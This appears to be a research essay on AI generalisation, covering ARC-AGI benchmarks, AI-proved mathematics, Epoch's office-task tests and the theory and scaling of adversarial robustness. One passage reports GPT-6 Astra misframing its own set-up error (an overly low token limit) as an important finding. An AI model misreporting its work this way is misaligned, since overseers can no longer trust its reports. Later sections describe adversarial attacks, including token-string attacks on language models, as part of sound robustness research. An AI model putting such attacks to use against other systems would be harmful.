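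Marcus sees Apple's results as support for his 1998 argument. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he dismisses Lawsen's reply as a joke full of mathematical errors. The reply did begin as a joke, and Lawsen corrected errors in it, but Apple nevertheless changed its river-crossing analysis.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus also gives some weight to the objection that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs too. He replies that people fail because their memory is limited, which doesn't excuse a machine's failure, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but the eight-disc failure is weak evidence of brittleness unless people with pen and paper do much better.

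The Tower of Hanoi experiment that Marcus cites in favour of hybrids comes from robotics. Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University tested vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. The best solved a three-block version of the puzzle 34% of the time, against 95% for a hybrid with a symbolic planner. On a four-block version that neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the purely neural models never did. Marcus takes this as a conceptual replication of Apple's result. But even the best neural model usually failed the three-block puzzle, which takes only seven moves, so these models struggle before a task needs long reasoning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the leading language models of 2026 would do with eight discs.

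*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates fundamental failures, which come from the design of the models and affect many tasks, from limitations in particular fields and from unstable answers to slightly altered questions. The survey counts limited working memory as fundamental, and losing track of the discs would fit that description. But it attributes these failures partly to attention spreading too thinly over complex tasks and partly to next-token training, and its remedies include chains of thought and further training as well as new architectures. A failure that is fundamental in this sense may therefore still be fixable with more training.

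### Measuring errors per step

The error rate per step can distinguish a model that has learned a procedure but makes occasional errors from one that has learned patterns that stop working on longer problems. Accuracy on whole problems collapses in both cases once the problems are long enough. If the model has learned a procedure, its error rate per step should stay about the same as problems grow beyond the longest training examples, and better models should have lower rates. If it has learned patterns, the rate should jump once problems exceed that length.

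To measure this, researchers would need an open model with fully public training data, so that they know which problem lengths and structures the examples cover. They could describe a newly invented procedure in plain words and ask the model to apply it for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, without tools and with an ample output limit. A program would record the first error, as Apple's did, and people would do the same problems with pen and paper. Testing successive models from one developer would show whether any rise in the error rate on longer problems shrinks with scale. Comparing runs with and without the full state restated at every step would show how much of the error comes from losing track of the state.

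## Tasks that no model was trained on

The letter strings and the Tower of Hanoi test whether a model can carry out a procedure that it has learned or been given. In other tasks, the model has to find the method itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) argues that reasoning models can automate any field that their training covered well and that has an exact check for right answers, but that they still depend on task-specific training. It also argues that people's ability to reason doesn't depend on knowing the field. Supporters of scaling, by contrast, expect models' skills to carry over to kinds of task that training never included. Results from puzzle games, open mathematical problems and office work are mixed on this question.

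### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids the same outlines with every closed one filled in yellow. The test-taker has to notice that only closed outlines are filled, whatever their size or shape. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people need about 300 seconds.

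The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, an entry that trained its network further during the test reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress. Larger pretrained models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

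ARC Prize doubts that the later gains came from adapting to new tasks. Since a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper quotes a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the data raised its score. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but the model can still practise on similar ones.

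### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a mouse click, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also treated two games as too similar if a program that could solve both was less than half as long as two separate programs.

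In the game cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy the pattern at the top left, which means turning the bucket the right way before dipping it.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize invited 458 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes. They played for 90 minutes, saw each game only once, and received the same information as the models. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than its baseline.

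ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In its data for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, as did eight of 11 for cd82 but only two of 12 for sp80. The baseline for later levels excludes people who got stuck before reaching them, so it is a higher standard than a typical person's performance.

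The table shows how scores have changed across the three tests. Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. "Standard" means the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next, while "adapter" means the harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Date | Test | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
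| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 53.5 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24 |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 91.25 |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | below 1 |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading model | 7.8 |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 standard, 99.9 adapter |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 standard, 100 adapter |
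| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 standard |

Memory clearly matters, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's score on the standard harness was also far above any score from July.

### From misread games to fewer moves than people

The early failures looked much as critics of scaling would have predicted. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

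Most often, a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one key turned the bucket and another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. They made a similar mistake with riddles whose tricks had been removed, inventing tricks that weren't there.

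A third kind of failure occurred when a model passed one level with a wrong theory and kept that theory in the next. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept to its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 tended instead to fail by listing the right idea among many others and not acting on it. Some of the games are hard for people too, and only three of ten people finished ka59.

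GPT-6 Astra largely overcame these failures. ARC Prize reports that, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on almost every level and 51.7% fewer on average. A system that simply tried everything could not use so few. The comparison favours Astra in one way, because the test counts actions in the game but not the thinking between them. People received five dollars for each game they finished within the session, so they had a reason to play quickly but none to save actions.

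Astra's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models remain bound to task-specific training, unless OpenAI trained it on many similar games. ARC Prize's account of the grid puzzles suggests how a developer could do this, since a program can generate games and check whether a player has completed a level. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did. Practice on games would not explain Astra's progress in mathematics, however. Other systems have also done well, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an offline one built on an open model scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

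ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". It said at the launch that a top score would not prove a system was AGI, and it also points to the test's narrow format. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas.

### Open problems in mathematics

Training data can't contain the solution to an unsolved problem, except in the occasional case where one has gone unnoticed in an old paper. Contamination therefore can't explain a new proof the way it might explain a good exam score.

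djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem rather than how hard it is, but it prevents an analyst from choosing only the problems that AI happened to solve.

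djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The suspicion arose because a single counterexample disproves a general statement and a computer can search for one. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, for the 372 problems on which OpenAI released results on 6 October.

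OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results have complete computer-checked proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

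In the most striking result, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which says that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

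The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because people had named it beforehand. Many of AI's earlier successes were on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians asking what makes those problems unusual. AI may have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), considers this doubt reasonable for the earlier results but not for this one. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. But one success with a human mathematician involved is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed alone.

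The proofs also show what the models take from their training. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used the trick, along with two papers built on it, to solve two problems that in Sauer's view "could not be farther apart". The trick was already in the literature, but nobody had published its use on those problems. Sauer observes that human mathematicians also reuse a few tricks throughout their careers, so recombining known ideas doesn't set models apart from people. The proofs refute the claim that models can solve only problems whose solutions they have seen, but they don't show whether models can solve problems without familiar methods.

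### Office work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

In an October round with earlier models, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded each result against the requirements it would apply to a person's work, and would hand a task over to AI if a model met all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted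 it.

One task included a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the models' token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up. In another task, Fable received many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable usually did it acceptably on the first try, and now partly automates that step.

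These failures are weaker evidence about novelty than the games, because planning a study or drawing a chart is hardly a new kind of task. The human standard also differs, since ARC Prize compared models with members of the public seeing a game for the first time, whereas Epoch's employees know what their employer wants. An employee on their first day might also fail some of the requirements.

### Why the results differ

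Part of the disagreement comes from how tasks are scored. Solving 9% of a list of open problems is a major achievement because mathematicians can keep the successes and ignore the failures. An employer can't ignore the errors in a report that is mostly right. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. The models might therefore be equally capable in both settings and still look far better in mathematics.

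Checkable answers help a system in training and in use, but a reliable check isn't enough by itself. The games were just as checkable in March, when leading models scored below 1%. Checkable fields also don't all advance together. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software part, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

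Length explains little. The proof about the zeta function runs to 199 pages, while the chart that Fable got wrong was a single graphic.

Closed rules matter more, because a proof remains valid regardless of who reads it and a game's winning condition never changes, whereas a chart's clarity depends on its readers. Unstated requirements alone can't be the obstacle, since the games have unstated goals too. In a game, though, a player soon finds out that a guess was wrong. Astra had no sign in Epoch's pilot experiment that its token limit was the problem, so it had to doubt its own interpretation. Opus faced a similar difficulty in ka59 when a wrong theory worked on the first level, although the second level gave it plenty of evidence against that theory.

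This suggests that current models can handle unfamiliar tasks when something outside them corrects their mistakes, but are much less reliable when they have to detect the mistakes themselves. Marcus expected Astra to do worse on open-ended tasks, which fits this pattern, but so does ARC Prize's explanation based on training coverage. Developers can most easily generate practice material for tasks that a program can check, so models have probably also had the most training on the tasks with the best feedback.

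### Separating feedback from practice

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing only the feedback on a task. In the games, they could stop telling players when they had completed a level. In the office tasks, an editor could list the requirements that each draft failed to meet, without explaining how to meet them. If feedback explains the results, models should lose much of their advantage in the games and come close to the employee standard in the office tasks. People, including some new to Epoch, would have to do both kinds of task under the same conditions.

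Testing the effect of practice requires an open model with public training data. Researchers could train one version on thousands of generated grid games and an otherwise identical one on no such games, then test both on ARC-AGI-3. Similar scores would support the scaling view that skills carry over, while a large difference would support ARC Prize's claim that reasoning depends on what the training data covers.

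For mathematics, the missing information is mostly about failed attempts and human help. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses existing lists, such as Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems, though it calls the rate of solving them a crude metric. A developer could commit to such a list, publish every attempt and record each human suggestion. That would show how often a model finds a proof by itself, and whether the problems it fails on require methods missing from the literature.

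## Why tiny changes to an input can mislead a model

New games are hard for a model because its training included nothing like them. Errors on adversarial examples are harder to explain, because each example is almost identical to an input that the model handles correctly. Researchers have proposed many explanations since 2013, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) say in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the field has still not reached a consensus. The explanations attribute the errors to different causes: the kind of network, the training data, the training objective or the network's size. Which one is correct therefore matters for the dispute over scaling. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

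### Many small pushes

Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly. The changes were too small to see, but they made AlexNet label the pictures as ostriches. The researchers suggested that such inputs lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Changes computed for one of their digit networks also fooled a smaller network 20% of the time, while random noise more than four times as strong did so only 5% of the time. This suggests that the pockets are not accidents of one network's training.

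Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. Suppose each weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may move each value by up to 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, so all the changes push the score the same way:

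150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be √150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 0.006. The earlier shift is larger by a factor of √150,528, about 388, which is the √n gap that Fawzi and colleagues proved. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat rather than a dog, the earlier shift multiplies those odds by about 11, while the random one changes them by less than 1%.

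Real networks are not linear, but developers favour nearly linear parts because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried an attack that would be exact for a linear model. They calculated once how the loss depends on each pixel, then moved every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction should raise the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten digits altered this way. The linear account also explains why an attack made for one network can also fool another, since networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

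Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that one may regard the usual families of models as "intrinsically flawed", because the same property makes them easy to train and to mislead. They also tested a network whose units respond only near a particular point in the input space. It misclassified 55% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, and deep versions were hard to train.

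This account best supports the view that the design is at fault. But Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists attack, and that ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. Linearity also can't be the whole cause. Salvatore and colleagues note that attacks that recalculate the harmful direction after every small step work better than a single large step, which would not happen if the network were linear.

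### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is 1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful but fragile feature might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats but that an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using such a texture just as it does for using ears and tails.

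To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and chose a new class at random for each training image. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, most of these photographs have the wrong label, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

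The new network could only have learned this from the nearly invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs. A small part of the accuracy may have come from robust patterns that leaked into the changes. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

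Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mainly the patterns used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced some robustness, which suggests that the training method isn't the only cause of fragility. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the resulting network classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacks. They found that fragile patterns remained in the supposedly robust images.

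Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues distinguish the causes by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. A change that also misleads the copies probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that misleads only the original exploits a quirk of that network, which they call an adversarial bug. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image and shifting its colours restored the right answer for 86% of the attacks designed to fool only one network, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary attacks. Weak attacks tended to exploit bugs, and stronger ones patterns in the data.

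If fragile patterns are the main cause, the simplest form of scaling, adding more photographs of the same kind, won't help, because the patterns predict the label just as well in a larger collection. But this doesn't show that the network lacks a component, since Ilyas and colleagues propose fixing the problem by training the network to reflect human priorities about which patterns should count.

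### Overlapping features

Superposition is a way of storing more features than a network has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Language models can hardly avoid it. Llama 3 8B, for example, has to score more than 128,000 possible tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

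aⱼ + sum over other features i of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. An ordinary input activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly. If 1,000 features each rise by 0.01 and each overlaps with feature j by 0.05, the reading of feature j rises by 0.5. This is the arithmetic of the linear account again, but applied inside the network.

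Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction that the theory predicted. When the training inputs were uncorrelated, different networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

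The evidence from real images is weaker. In CIFAR-10 classifiers, the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded against the wider networks. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is enough to cause fragility, but not that it is necessary.

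Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect superposition is the main cause of this fragility. In their small networks, more superposition made attacks more harmful, and training on attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as the original images did. They also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled photographs, proposing that the changes contain overlapping traces of useful features. But they have no way to alter superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the fragility it causes.

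Gorton and Lewis infer an unavoidable trade-off, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. Scale could help, since a larger network has room to store the same features with less overlap. But it could instead store more features with as much overlap as before.

### Classes that fill the space

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network gave a class such as "cat" a probability of 90%, and repeated this many times. They then counted the directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. A class that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image, so a small change to any image can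 move it into that class.

CLIP did no better, despite its much broader training data. Its classes filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did the set of images that matched a string of gibberish. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attack better had classes with fewer dimensions, although the classes of the most robust network still had about 250. Some of the images generated from the most robust networks looked like a horse, dog or deer instead of noise.

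The measurement depends on the fragility it is supposed to explain. Each search begins with noise, which varies in every direction, and stops once the network is confident. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the result is still mostly noise and the count comes out high. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the size of the classes causes the fragility.

### Accuracy against robustness

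Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Suppose one feature gives the right answer 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each lean towards the right answer by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, and its accuracy falls below 1%. The same change can't reverse the strong feature, because its value is either 1 or −1.

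In this example, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack. More data wouldn't change that, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method based on this conflict. It treats the error rate under attack as the sum of the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that are correctly classified but too close to a border. Developers can choose how much weight to give each part.

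Accuracy and robustness may not conflict on real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes in standard datasets are well separated, and proved that this separation allows a function to be both accurate and robust. They attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods. The proof shows that such a function exists, but not whether more compute and data would lead training to find it.

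### The argument for larger networks

The best theoretical argument for scale comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that no small change can have a large effect. For n training examples with d values each, and a model with p parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, they prove that

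Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant K fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/K² for one of them to be likely to fit. Rearranging this inequality gives the law. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about n × d parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all.

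For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that this means at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training to resist attacks had 0.1 to 1 billion, so robust networks may have been missing because nobody had built one large enough. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimate highly speculative, since it depends on a guess that images effectively vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. But the need for larger networks fits experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which resisting strong attacks took a much larger network than classifying ordinary images did.

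The law gives a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters may still be fragile. It also assumes that the data have a particular geometric regularity. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without this assumption, about n parameters may be enough. The bound depends on the ratio of p to n, so it stays the same when developers increase both together, as they do when they train language models on about 20 tokens per parameter. The law may not apply to those models, because they see most of their text only a few times and don't fit it as closely as the law assumes.

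### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the most successful defence for image classifiers, minimises the adversarial risk instead of the ordinary loss:

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the attacker's change. For each batch of images, a program first searches for the most harmful changes within the bound e. It takes several small steps that raise the loss, returning to the edge of the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The training procedure then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Because of the repeated searches, this requires much more computation than ordinary training. Adding random noise to the images cannot replace the searches. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on attacks reduced a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%,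 but training on noise left it at 86% or more.

Like any worst-case guarantee, the protection covers only the permitted changes, not others such as bending the image or altering a few pixels a lot. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another and sometimes reduces robustness to the other. Training on several kinds at once is also difficult. In Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), a network trained on three kinds of attack got only 50% of attacked handwritten digits right. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports better results from a method that combines the attacks at every step of the search for a harmful change.

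Adversarial training makes a model more robust without changing its architecture, so the fragility comes at least partly from training. But someone has to specify in advance which input changes the training will cover, whereas people seem to ignore many kinds of harmless change without practising on each one.

### Whether the same images sway people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that images altered to fool neural networks also increased people's error rate when they saw the images only briefly. In one condition, both available answers were wrong, and people chose the one the attack targeted more often than by chance. A general loss of image quality would not explain that preference, so some of the patterns that mislead networks also affect human vision, at least when people have little time.

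This is far from the near-total failure that attacks cause in networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that nobody knew of any proper adversarial images for people. People can sometimes guess how a network will misread a picture, but the paper distinguishes this from being fooled themselves. The comparison favours people in one respect, because an attacker can calculate the most harmful change for a network but not for a brain. A fairer test would compare people with networks that face only attacks computed on other networks.

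### Telling the accounts apart

The simple models show that fragility can have more than one cause. The classifier in the example by Tsipras and colleagues uses each feature separately, so superposition cannot be what makes it fragile. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is genuine evidence for one class, and compression alone makes the network fragile. How much each cause contributes in real networks is still an open question.

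Researchers could reduce superposition in a real classifier without changing its training images. If attacks then needed much larger changes, superposition would be a major cause. If attacks worked as well as before, and a new network trained on the attacked images still learned to recognise normal photographs, fragile patterns would be the better explanation. Researchers could test the account of Salvatore and colleagues by training a network to shrink its classes without showing it any attacks, then checking whether it became more robust.

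Researchers could test whether networks are fragile because they have too few parameters by training networks of increasing size on the same images, both with and without adversarial attacks. If robustness kept rising with size under ordinary training, greater size alone would be improving it. If robustness rose only when training included attacks, the training objective would matter as well as size. If it levelled off in both cases well beyond n × d parameters, where n is the number of training images and d is the estimated number of dimensions in which the images actually vary, a shortage of parameters could not be the limit.

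## Whether larger models and longer reasoning resist adversarial inputs

If networks are fragile because they are too small, larger ones should resist attacks better. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, including the Pythia family, whose members share a design and training data. They trained each model to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email, and attacked it by adding a short string of tokens to each text. Their attack success rate counts only texts the model classified correctly before the attack, so a larger model can't look more robust just because it is more accurate.

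On film reviews, an attack that almost always worked against the smallest Pythia model worked less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was a poor guide to robustness, since the smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

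Size helped more reliably when training included attacks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more compute to get there. Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker has to spend when the defender spends more on such training. For a fixed attack success rate, their results roughly follow

attacker's compute ∝ (defender's compute)ˢ

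with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent a hundred times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. This favours the attacker as both budgets grow, but the attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. If that trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from fairly small models, and it compares rates of growth, not total costs. The defender pays for training once, while the attacker pays again for every text.

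Superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness either. Howe and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues defeated superhuman Go programs with simple attacks.

### Irrelevant phrases

Readable text can mislead a model. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), researchers added irrelevant phrases to questions for a model that normally answered 33.5% of them correctly. Four phrases containing words to which the model was sensitive, such as "not" and "same", together cut its accuracy to 3.3%. Phrases built from words with little influence on the model cut it only to 27.1%.

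The model was far weaker than today's, so these numbers don't indicate current error rates. They do show that the effect of irrelevant text depends heavily on whether someone chose it to cause errors. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put random letters, which nobody had chosen to cause errors, in front of exam questions, and the average accuracy of most of the 2026 models they tested barely changed.

### Vision models trained on attacks

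The largest gains from scale have come from adversarial training of image classifiers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a network of about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 71% when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was more than ten points higher than in earlier work.

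For comparison, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that ResNet-101, a much smaller network that also had adversarial training, scored 71.0% on ordinary photographs and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The attacks eliminated about 15% of the large network's correct answers and about 41% of the small one's. This comparison is rough because the networks also differ in training and the figures come from separate tests. The large network's billion parameters are also well below the 10 to 100 billion that Bubeck and Sellke estimated a robust ImageNet classifier would need, so their estimate remains untested.

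AdvXL increased model size, data and adversarial training together. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) help separate their effects in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with different vision encoders. They then attacked each version with full access to its parameters, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four sets of questions about images.

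| Vision encoder | Adversarial training of the encoder | Ordinary images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | CLIP, later tuned on ImageNet | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 36.6 | 10.1 |
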